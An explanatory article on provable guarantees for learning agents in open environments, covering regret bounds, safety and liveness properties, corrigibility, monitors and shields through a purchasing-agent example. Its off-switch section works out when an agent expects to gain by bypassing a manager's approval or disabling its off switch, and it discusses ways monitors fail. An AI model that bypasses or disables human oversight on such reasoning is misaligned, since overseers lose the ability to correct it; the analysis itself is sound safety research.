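# Provable Guarantees for Learning Agents in Open Environments

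## What a guarantee about a learning agent says

A guarantee about a learning agent is a theorem that if the agent's environment meets certain assumptions, then its behavior has a certain property, often with a stated probability or after a stated time. Most of these theorems come from reinforcement learning, the study of algorithms that learn to act by trial and error, and from game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. The need for them has grown as companies and individuals use software agents to deal with strangers, because nobody can test an agent beforehand with every stranger it will meet.

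### Agents, environments and learning

An agent, in this literature, is anything that repeatedly acts and observes the result. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) divides this interaction into numbered steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward for every possible history and action.

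These definitions already cover learning. An agent that permanently stops buying from a seller after the first bad delivery follows one unchanging policy, even though its behaviour changes. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) uses the term differently, describing an agent as a running copy of an algorithm that estimates features of the environment from the history and then generates a new policy at every step. Guarantees usually concern a policy in Leike's wider sense, the whole rule including the learning, because losses during learning are real losses.

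The definitions also count everything outside the agent, including other agents, as part of the environment. For a buyer, a seller who raises prices after a run of easy sales is part of an environment whose response depends on the history. Much of the theory excludes such environments by assuming a Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. Leike remarks that learning agents are not Markov, because their actions depend on their entire history. So the best-known theorems generally don't cover a buyer who faces a seller that learns.

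Language-model agents fit the same framework. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model that repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the outcome. The text in the model's context serves as the history, and the probabilities of its next action given that text are the policy.

### The parts of the theorem

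Leike states the general problem of reinforcement learning in one line: given a class of environments, choose a policy that earns as much expected reward as possible in any of them. He leaves it vague on purpose, because a policy that earns more in one environment may earn less in another. A guarantee makes the problem precise. In full, it has roughly this form:

> For every environment in the class M, an agent that follows the policy π has the property P, with probability at least 1 − δ, within T steps.

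The first clause contains the assumptions. A wider class M covers more of the environments the agent may meet, but fewer properties can be proved for it. Some researchers replace "for every environment" with an average over environments. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) treats the environment as random because the designer does not know it, and takes good expected performance as a reasonable aim. This is sensible when natural processes determine the environment. But a counterparty (another agent, human or machine, whose actions affect what the agent receives) can choose its own behaviour, and may well choose behaviour that the designer thought improbable and that the agent handles badly.

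A great deal depends on the last two clauses, on probability and time. A common type of bound, called "probably approximately correct", uses a chosen margin ε and a chosen failure probability δ. It limits the number of steps on which the agent falls short of the best policy by more than ε. If the margin is 0.1, the failure probability 5% and the limit 1,000 steps, then with probability at least 95% the agent makes no more than 1,000 choices that are worse than optimal by over 0.1. This is a finite-time guarantee, and an operator can compare its limit with a budget. It does not fix when the bad steps occur, so they could all come early, when they do little harm, or some could come on the day of the largest order.

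A guarantee about the limit gives no such number. Leike proves one for Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, in proportion to how strongly it currently believes each, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. If the true environment is on the agent's countable list of hypotheses, the expected gap between the agent's prospects and those of the best policy shrinks to zero over time. The theorem gives no rate, so an agent could do badly for the first billion steps without contradicting it. Leike also builds an example in which Thompson sampling, with probability one, makes the same serious mistake infinitely often. This is consistent with the theorem because the mistake becomes ever rarer. Convergence to optimal therefore doesn't imply that the agent eventually stops making serious mistakes.

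### Proofs and tests

A proof about a learning algorithm holds in every environment of the class, including environments nobody has thought of, whereas a test covers one trained system in the situations the testers tried. A system can do well in tests without any such proof. Leike reports that DQN, a neural-network system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. At the time he wrote, he reports, nobody had a convergence guarantee for learning with nonlinear approximators, the family that DQN's networks belong to. Conversely, Leike's own theorems cover algorithms that nobody could run in full, because he sets aside limits on computing power.

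Tests are weakest for assessing counterparties. Reid and colleagues point out that one observed instance shows that a counterparty can cheat, but showing that it cannot would take an exhaustive search against someone who is trying to avoid detection. They add that test results become outdated. A booking agent that passed its tests in a market with a handful of rivals may, six months later, compete with dozens whose strategies have adapted. A proof does not become outdated in this way, but its assumptions can stop being true, and nothing in the proof shows when they do.

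### Open environments

Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their August 2026 report for the Australian government. They sort deployments of agents into three tiers by the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents that interact.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent comes from |
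| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared framework | The framework vouches for its members |
| Open environments | No central authority; some agents adopt voluntary standards | Verification, or none |

An open environment is one where an agent meets others that share no rules, operator or verified identity with it. An organisation enters one through how it deploys its agents, regardless of their skill, and can do so without noticing. For example, a service desk built for human customers leaves the first tier as soon as a customer sends their own agent to talk to it.

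For this tier, Reid and colleagues advise operators to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial and exploitative, even if it seems cooperative at first. They reason that an agent can infer trustworthiness only from behaviour over many interactions, and an adversary controls its own behaviour. The advice is about deploying agents, but mathematically it means that the class M should include counterparties that behave well only as long as doing so benefits them.

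Such agents are already in use. OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, lets people run agents that check in to flights and navigate customer-service systems on the open web, without a preset list of approved counterparties. During long coding tasks, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, calls outside web services that nobody has vetted.

### A purchasing agent

The theorems are easier to judge with a simple example, in which a company gives a purchasing agent a budget and a list of goods to buy. In each round, the agent sees offers from sellers it does not know, each with a price and a description, and accepts one or declines them all. After paying, it finds out what arrives. Its reward is the value of the goods to the company minus the price, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Some sellers are honest and some ship inferior goods. Others deliver small orders faithfully,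 then take the money for a large one and deliver nothing, a pattern Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal.

Besides dealing with unfamiliar sellers, an agent may use tools made by strangers. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that picks a product-comparison tool from a public directory, where the tool may skew its comparisons or secretly collect the data that passes through it. Other agents increasingly write the tools in such directories. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found signs of AI authorship in 6% of one common type of tool server in early 2025 and in 62% a year later. If a guarantee treats the sellers as possible adversaries but the agent's own sources of information as reliable, the statement of the guarantee should include that assumption.

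### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

The purchasing agent is a realistic example, which makes it awkward to calculate with. The prisoner's dilemma reduces the question of trust to two players who simultaneously choose whether to be honest or to cheat. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff, and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
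| Agent cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the repeated game, the same two players play round after round and remember what happened. A strategy is game theory's word for a policy, a rule that gives the next move, or the probability of each move, for every history.

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. In a single round, cheating is always the best response, since it earns 5 instead of 3 against an honest partner and 1 instead of 0 against a cheating one. When the game is repeated, the best response depends on the partner's strategy. A partner playing tit-for-tat starts out honest and then copies the agent's previous move. Over 100 rounds against this partner, an agent that always cheats earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104, while an agent that is always honest earns 300. If the agent knows which round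 is the last, its best response is to be honest for 99 rounds and cheat in the last, for a total of 302. Against a partner who is always honest, the best response is to cheat in every round, for a total of 500. No single strategy is best against both partners, and in an open environment the agent does not know which one it is facing.

The maxmin value is the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. Here it is 1 per round. Cheating every time secures it, because the payoff is then 1 or 5. Honesty guarantees only 0, and an agent that is honest with probability p and otherwise cheats averages only 1 − p against a partner who always cheats. Guaranteeing the maxmin value therefore requires no assumptions about the partner, but it is only a third of the 3 per round that two honest players each earn. The purpose of such assumptions is, roughly, to close that gap.

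A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both players to cheat. In a game with no known last round, where each player cares about the long-run average, two players who always cheat are still in equilibrium, and each averages 1. Two tit-for-tat players are also in equilibrium, and each averages 3. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that cheats every other round averages 2.5, and one that cheats every round averages 1 in the long run. So a theorem that players reach a Nash equilibrium does not establish whether they will score well.

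### Regret

Most guarantees about learning measure an agent by its regret, the shortfall of its total reward against a stated benchmark. Leike takes as the benchmark the best policy for the true environment, the one a fully informed agent would follow:

$$\text{Regret}_m(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'} G_m(\pi',\mu)-G_m(\pi,\mu)$$

Here μ is the environment, π is the agent's policy, m is the number of steps, and G_m is a policy's expected total reward over those steps. The first term is the best policy's expected reward, and the second is the agent's.

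Suppose the purchasing agent has two sellers, and an order brings an average reward of 0.8 from the first and 0.5 from the second, whatever the agent has done before. The best policy always buys from the first seller and has an expected total reward of 80 over 100 orders. An agent that places 20 of those orders with the second seller while it learns which is better has an expected total of 80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.5 = 74. Its regret is the difference, 6, or 0.06 per order. If it then stays with the first seller, its total regret remains 6 and the average per order falls towards zero, so its regret is sublinear. If it instead keeps sending every fifth order to the second seller, its average regret stays at 0.06 per order. Leike calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in it.

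A claim of "low regret" is empty unless it names the benchmark. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* defines regret relative to any reference policy the designer chooses. Relative to the policy of always buying from the second seller, the same agent has a regret of 50 − 74 = −24. If the counterparty reacts to the agent, it also matters which alternatives are compared and whether the comparison includes the counterparty's reactions to them. External, swap and policy regret differ on these two points.

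A guarantee can take the form of an upper bound on maximum regret, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as a policy's largest regret over a class of models. Such a bound holds for every environment in the class. Leike quotes one for Markov decision processes in which no mistake is permanent. After t steps, regret is at most of the order of dS√(At), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and d is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. With 10 states, 4 actions and d equal to 5, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is 10,000 after 10,000 steps. This is uninformative because an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 cannot lose more than 10,000 in that time. After a million steps the bound is 100,000, or 0.1 per step, which starts to be informative. A purchasing agent that places a few hundred orders a year would need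 thousands of years to place a million.

### The choices behind a guarantee

Whoever states a guarantee, or has to judge one, faces a series of choices, and the earlier ones narrow the later.

1. The property: what the agent should do or never do, in terms precise enough to prove.
2. The limits on the agent's own actions, which hold whatever it has learned.
3. The class of environments, and in particular whether the agent can recover from its mistakes and whether the truth is among the hypotheses it considers.
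4. The model of the counterparty, which may be a complete unknown, an exploiter of learners, a fellow learner, or a party whose program or identity the agent can check.
5. The check, in deployment, that the assumptions behind the first four choices actually hold.

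## Writing the desired conduct as a provable statement

Suppose a company wants its purchasing agent neither to cheat nor to be cheated. Before anyone can prove that the agent meets these requirements, someone has to define which histories count as cheating. If the requirements are read literally, no policy can satisfy both against every partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that never cheats must be honest in every round, so a partner who always cheats will exploit it every time. To guarantee that it is never cheated, the agent would have to cheat in every round, because the players move simultaneously and its partner could cheat in any round in which it is honest.

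A slightly weaker version is achievable, in which the agent never cheats a partner who has been honest so far and no partner exploits its honesty more than once. The grim trigger strategy does both by being honest until the partner first cheats and cheating in every round after that. Over T rounds it earns at least T − 1, which is only 1 less than the maxmin value, and it still earns 3 per round with an honest partner. The drawback is that a single lapse by an otherwise honest partner ends cooperation for good.

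It helps to separate what the purchasing agent does from what the sellers do. "The agent never claims a refund for goods that arrived" concerns only the agent's own actions. "No seller ever ships inferior goods to the agent" depends on the sellers, and the agent can guarantee it only by never buying anything. A workable statement about being cheated usually limits how much the agent can lose.

### Safety properties

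Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined two basic kinds of program property in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. For a purchasing agent, a run is the complete history of its dealings, including everything the sellers do.

A safety property is a statement that something never happens. Formally, if a run σ violates the property P, there is a finite number of steps i after which the violation is beyond repair:

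$$\sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall\beta:\;\sigma_i\beta\notin P$$

Here σ_i is the first i steps of the run and β is any continuation. A finite record is therefore enough to show that an agent lacks the property.

As an example, let U_j(t) be the total in euros that the agent has paid seller j, by step t, for goods that have not arrived. A company could require that

$$U_j(t)\le 500\quad\text{for every seller } j \text{ and every step } t.$$

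Suppose the agent pays a seller only when the payment would leave the total paid for undelivered goods at €500 or less. The proof that this balance never exceeds €500 is what Alpern and Schneider call an invariance argument. The balance starts at zero, a payment can't raise it above €500, and an arrival lowers it. Nothing else changes it. Money paid for goods that never arrive stays in the balance, so a seller who stops delivering can gain at most €500.

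This proof holds for every possible seller, whatever the agent has learned. It assumes that the record of payments and arrivals is accurate and that every payment passes through the check. A shield (a component outside the learner) can enforce the second condition. The property doesn't protect against inferior goods, which do arrive and so don't count towards the balance, or against a seller who opens a new account and can then take another €500.

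### Properties that something eventually happens

Alpern and Schneider call a property a liveness property if every finite history α has some continuation β that satisfies it:

$$\forall\alpha\;\exists\beta:\;\alpha\beta\in P$$

It is never too late for the required event, so no finite record can refute the claim. For example, a company might require that whenever an order is 30 days late, the agent eventually claims a refund. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, has the symbols G for "always" and F for "eventually", and expresses the requirement as

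$$G(\text{late}_k\rightarrow F\,\text{claimed}_k)\quad\text{for every order } k.$$

A proof of such a property needs a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall for ever. Suppose the agent files one claim per working day, oldest first. The number of claims ahead of a given one drops by one each working day and cannot go below zero, so the agent eventually files it. This again holds for every possible seller. Proving that the agent eventually receives the money would require an assumption about the sellers, because a seller can delay for ever.

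"Eventually" is also too weak for most operators, since a claim filed after ten years satisfies it. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property, because if the agent must file within 20 working days, any failure occurs on a definite day. The deadline needs an extra assumption, that no claim ever has more than 19 others ahead of it.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. On a strict reading, "the agent buys nothing until the manager approves the budget" requires that the approval eventually come. It then combines the safety property that no purchase precedes the approval with the liveness property that the manager eventually approves. The agent can guarantee that it won't buy early, but the approval is up to the manager. Splitting a requirement this way is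 a practical way to find the part that depends on somebody else.

### Performance bounds

Safety and liveness properties classify single runs as acceptable or unacceptable. A performance bound usually concerns an average over many possible runs, so one bad run doesn't refute it, as the agent may have chosen well and been unlucky. Regret bounds are one type. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use another, in which an algorithm takes N samples of how the environment responds and then outputs a policy π. The requirement is that

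$$\Pr\left(V^{\pi}\ge V^{*}-\varepsilon\right)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where V^π is the expected value of the learned policy, V* is that of the best policy, and the probability is over the samples.

Suppose the purchasing agent has a trial period with two sellers. The company wants at least a 95% chance that the agent chooses a seller whose average reward is within 0.1 of the better one's. The agent places n orders with each seller and keeps the one with the higher average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages of independent samples differ from their true values, the chance that it keeps a seller who is worse by more than 0.1 is at most e^(−0.01n). This is just under 5% when n is 300, so 600 trial orders are enough.

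The calculation assumes that each seller's deliveries are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A seller who recognises the trial period can ship good products until it ends, and the bound then gives no information about later orders.

### Deference to a human

A rule that every order above €1,000 waits for a manager's approval is a safety property. We can also ask whether an agent that is trying to serve the company would ever expect to do better by bypassing the manager. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this incentive in *The Off-Switch Game*, using a model of one robot and one human.

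The robot wants to maximise the human's benefit and is considering an action, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to the human. It has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a large order worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. If it orders immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If it waits, a faultless manager approves the order only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 3.2 is the expected loss that the manager prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever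 the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real managers make mistakes. If the manager decides wrongly with probability e, whether the order is good or bad, waiting yields

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10-0.4e\times 8=6-9.2e.$$

This equals 2.8 when e is about 0.35. If the manager errs more often than that, the agent expects to serve the company better by ordering without approval. At an error rate of 0.5, the manager's decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting yields only 1.4.

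The threshold depends heavily on how confident the agent is. If it thinks the order is good with probability 0.95, acting yields 9.1 and waiting yields 9.5 − 9.9e, so bypassing the manager looks better once the error rate e is just above 4%.

| | Order is good with probability 0.6 | Order is good with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| Waiting, manager never errs | 6.0 | 9.5 |
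| Waiting, manager errs 10% of the time | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Waiting, manager errs 35% of the time | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Waiting, manager errs 50% of the time | 1.4 | 4.6 |

This matters in an open environment because sellers supply much of the agent's information. A seller who persuades the agent that an order is almost certainly good also weakens its incentive to ask the manager.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

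$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π̇ is how quickly this probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is more uncertain, or if the human's decisions follow the action's value more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

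A designer can't simply make the agent very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that their model is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. With another source, the robot might do better to disable its off switch, find out what the action is worth, and then decide.

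### Agents designed to accept correction

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) makes corrigibility part of the agent's objective. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights decrease in that order, and the gaps are large enough that success at the task can't compensate for a failure to wait, a lie or an irreversible effect.

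For a single decision, every optimal policy provably waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. Among the policies that do this with the smallest side effects, an optimal policy is one that does best at the task. The main step of the proof replaces each direct action in a policy with waiting. Let the terms of the objective have weights α₁ to α₅, and let task reward lie between −B and B. The replacement raises the first term from −1 to +1, a gain of 2α₁, while the other terms lose at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. With B equal to 1 and weights of 10, 5, 4, 2.5 and 1, the gain is 20 and the loss at most 12.5, so waiting is always better. Unlike in the off-switch game, this result doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty or the human's competence, because the objective rewards waiting for its own sake.

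It also avoids an oddity of models in which the agent waits only to gain information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which Nayebi cites, the human and the agent each see only part of the situation, and giving the human more information can reduce the agent's incentive to wait.

Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi gives an example in which an action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. A perfectly corrigible agent waits for approval, receives it and takes the action, even though switching off would have been better. Much the same can happen with a purchasing agent whose manager approves orders without reading them. To prove that the agent benefits the human, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever that has the higher expected value, and that switching off isn't harmful on average.

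He also allows for objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly. In a single decision, the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the error in the learned objective. The theorem requires a limit on the learning error in every possible history, although the abstract describes it as a mean-squared error. A limit on every history is much more demanding, because an adversarial seller can look for the histories in which the learned objective is most wrong.

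The guarantee becomes much weaker over many rounds. It multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round, where the discount factor γ is the weight of next round's reward relative to this round's. With γ equal to 1/3 and ten rounds, the multiplier is about 29,500. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3, and suggests clipping the rewards for higher values. But he gets 1/3 by adjusting one weight at a time. The weights must also stay in decreasing order, and with that requirement his conditions all hold at once only for γ below 1/11. An agent with such a γ values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of one now, so it is a poor model of an agent that plans a year's purchases.

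His multi-round guarantee of benefit to the human is weaker still. It requires the expected task reward in even the worst safe round to be at least the maximum possible reward for a round. As he defines these quantities, this is true only if every safe round achieves the maximum.

All of this assumes that nobody tampers with the agent. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) limits an earlier proof to "non-hostile universes" and warns that hostile ones may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features. Nayebi notes that adversaries in an open-ended world can overwrite the agent's five values.

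### Goals that agents cannot reliably learn

Researchers have used linear temporal logic to specify goals for learning agents because writing "eventually reach the goal" is often easier than designing a suitable reward. Yang and colleagues ask which of these goals an agent can learn to a chosen accuracy, with a chosen probability, in every Markov decision process, using a number of samples fixed in advance. They find that the learnable goals are only those whose success or failure is always decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "the stock lasts for the next 100 days".

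Their argument uses two environments that look the same but need opposite policies. In purchasing terms, suppose the agent needs a long-term supplier and must negotiate with either A or B in each round. Each round has a small probability p of ending in a binding contract, and otherwise ends without a result. In one market, A's contract is good and B's is a fraud that ties up the budget for ever. In the other, the reverse is true. The goal is to eventually sign a good contract.

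The best policy always negotiates with the honest supplier, and succeeds with probability 1. But until the agent has seen a contract concluded, it can't tell which market it is in. Whatever policy it chooses, its probabilities of success in the two markets add up to 1, so it can't be close to optimal in both. The probability of seeing at least one contract in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples:

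$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For a failure probability δ of 5%, the agent needs at least 2,302 samples if p is one in a thousand, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since it doesn't know p, no fixed number of samples is enough, even if it collects them in a simulator, where a fraudulent contract does no harm.

The same argument applies to "never sign the fraudulent contract", even though this is a safety property. The proof of the €500 limit still holds because that limit depends on the agent's own payments, whose effect on the balance the designer knows, whereas avoiding the fraud requires knowing where each negotiation may lead.

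A deadline removes the problem. If the goal is a good contract within 1,000 rounds and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only about 0.1% of the time, so choosing the wrong supplier lowers the chance of success by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Any p large enough to matter before the deadline is also large enough for the agent to detect in a feasible number of samples. Discounted rewards work similarly, because events far in the future barely affect the total. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the positive result to a broader class of goals, roughly those whose value can be calculated to any desired accuracy from a long enough finite history.

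Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on their pair of environments, with p ranging from 0.1 down to 0.001. As p fell, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

Knowing more about the environment can help too. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved that some temporal-logic goals have no algorithm with this kind of guarantee. They note that one exists if the agent knows which transitions are possible, even if it doesn't know their probabilities. Yang and colleagues mention another option, a known minimum for every nonzero probability. If that minimum is 1%, their lower bound is never more than 230 samples. An engineer may be able to justify such a minimum for a machine that breaks down at random, but it is much harder to justify for a seller,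 who can make fraud rare enough to escape notice.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, a procedure that takes the program of any agent and determines whether it will ever break a given rule. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what programs compute rather than how their code is written. No single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

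*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) proves that no checker can detect harm to humans in every program. The same argument applies to overspending. For any program T and input I, one can build a purchasing agent that first runs T on I and then exceeds its budget. The agent overspends if and only if T eventually stops. A checker that could detect overspending in every agent could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The paper assumes that a superintelligence can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input, and concludes that nobody can guarantee its containment.

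This conclusion goes further than the theorem. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a particular program may still have a simple proof. The agent with the €500 limit has one. If the payment system refuses any payment over budget, even the agent built around T can't overspend. A checker can also answer "unknown". A company that deploys only agents with a proof will reject some safe ones, but it won't accept an unsafe one as long as the proofs are correct.

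Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those used for train scheduling. They object that these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems, but argue that designers should build systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned and require every system to stop after finitely many steps.

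So the disagreement is mainly about how much useful work a restricted design can do, which computability theory doesn't settle. Building an agent from safe parts also requires a proof that the parts remain safe when combined. For example, two payments may each be within the budget but together exceed it.

Limiting the number of steps also helps. Nayebi shows that it is impossible in general to decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever stop being corrigible, but argues that a randomised check is feasible over a fixed number of steps. But sampling alone can't establish that the probability of a violation is exactly zero. 3,000 runs without a violation show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one run in a thousand would contain one. His check also takes a description of the environment as input, which for an agent that deals with strangers would have to include the strangers'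 programs.

### Signs of a badly chosen property

A simple way to test a specification is to imagine an agent that declines every offer. It never has more than €500 outstanding with a seller, never makes a false refund claim and never exceeds its budget. It also satisfies the requirement to claim refunds for late orders, because it has no orders. As Alpern and Schneider point out, a safety property can never require that something happens. If a company also wants useful work, it has to add a requirement that the inactive agent doesn't meet, such as a regret bound. If a seller's goods bring an average reward of 0.8 per order, an agent that buys nothing has a regret of at least 80 after 100 rounds.

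Another sign of trouble is a quantity that nobody can observe, such as a seller's honesty. Nayebi's truthfulness term compares the agent's messages with the true state of the world, which neither the agent nor the human can see in his model. A proof can use such a quantity, but anyone who builds the system needs a measurable substitute. Nayebi suggests checking the agent's statements against retrieved documents. The guarantee then depends on how closely the substitute matches the truth, which nobody can measure directly.

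A good substitute can be very hard to find when a requirement concerns harm in the wider world, but it is easier to find when the requirement concerns a delivery of goods. A company could require that the agent reorder from a seller only if at most 2 of 50 randomly chosen units from the last delivery fail inspection, instead of requiring that it never reorder from a seller of inferior goods. Anyone with the inspection records can check whether the agent followed this rule. The company can also calculate how often the rule lets bad deliveries through. For example, a large delivery in which 10% of the units are defective still passes about 11% of the time.

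## Limiting the agent's own actions whatever it has learned

The €500 limit on undelivered goods holds whatever the agent has learned, because a fixed check outside the learner permits or refuses each payment. Guarantees like this need the fewest assumptions, since they concern only actions that the company can block by itself. Reid and colleagues observe that as agents move from internal systems into open environments, the available controls are increasingly beyond the deploying organisation's reach. The organisation can still enforce limits on the agent's own actions.

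A spending cap is the simplest example. Suppose the payment system permits a purchase only if its price is at most €500 and the day's total, including this purchase, is at most €2,000. The agent then cannot spend more than 30 × 2,000 = €60,000 in 30 calendar days. This holds for every set of sellers, including those who work together or have studied the agent. Unlike the limit on undelivered goods, the cap doesn't require a record of what arrived. A 720-hour period that starts at noon includes parts of 31 calendar days, so the bound for that period is €62,000.

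This calculation does not use the €500 cap, which limits what a seller can take with a single order. The same seller can still collect €2,000 in a day through four orders.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps one at a time and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can use only the steps so far, and the program may end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation that later steps might repair. The paper concludes that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. For example, a monitor can prevent a service provider from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it can't guarantee the service, because the provider can stop. Similarly, a monitor can block the purchasing agent's new orders until the agent files an overdue refund claim, but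 it can't make the agent file the claim.

The monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, stopping the agent doesn't enforce the deadline of 20 working days for refund claims, because the days keep passing. Schneider makes this point about a limit in seconds on how long a user may wait for a resource. If the limit instead counts the program's steps, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. The company could therefore have the monitor block the agent from placing more than 20 new orders while a claim is overdue. To enforce the original deadline, the company would need a component that can file the claim if the agent doesn't.

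A monitor can't check directly whether an agent keeps a secret. Suppose the company doesn't want sellers to learn the highest price it would pay. Whether the agent's offers reveal that price depends on what it would have offered if the price had been different, and no single run shows this. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding all messages after the program has read a certain file. This rule would keep the price secret, but the agent couldn't negotiate after reading it.

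None of this works unless the monitor sees every relevant step, can stop a step before it takes effect, and can't be altered by the program. For the spending cap, every payment must pass through the check before the money leaves, and the agent must be unable to edit the caps or the day's total. If the agent also has the number of a company credit card, it can exceed the cap however well the check works.

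### Building a shield

Comparing a price with a cap is enough when the agent knows the full cost at the time of purchase. But an action that breaks no rule can still leave the agent unable to prevent a later violation. Suppose each seller may collect a delivery charge of up to €50 later the same day, by a direct debit that the payment check can't block. If the agent has spent €1,500 and places an order for €500, its total reaches the €2,000 cap, and any delivery charge will exceed it.

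*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to construct a shield that plans ahead for such cases. The construction has four parts.

1. A safety automaton is a machine with finitely many states that follows the run and enters an error state if the run breaks the rule. Here it keeps the day's total s in whole euros, and any total above 2,000 is an error.
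2. An abstraction is a simplified model of everything the environment might do next. Here each order leads to at most one charge, of at most €50, on the same day. The model counts the number k of orders whose charge may still come.
3. A safety game combines the automaton and the abstraction. The environment and the agent take turns, and the agent loses if the run reaches an error state while the environment has behaved as the abstraction allows.
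4. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent in this region.

To find the winning region, start with every state in which the total is at most €2,000, and repeatedly remove the states from which the environment can force the run out of the remaining set. In the example, the first round removes the states in which one more charge could break the cap, the next round those in which two could, and so on. The states that remain satisfy

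$$s+50k\le 2000.$$

An order at price p adds p to the total and one to the number of possible charges, so the shield permits it only if s + p + 50(k + 1) ≤ 2000. With €1,500 spent and no possible charges outstanding, it permits an order of up to €450.

The shield is correct because the run starts in the winning region and never leaves it, and no state in the region breaks the rule. From each state in the region, at least one action keeps the run there whatever the environment does next, and the shield permits only such actions.

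Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. In their example, a valve that fills a 100-litre tank must stay open for at least three seconds and may let in two litres a second, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A cruder abstraction leads to more blocking. If the company knew only that delivery charges never exceed €200, the largest permitted order above would fall from €450 to €300.

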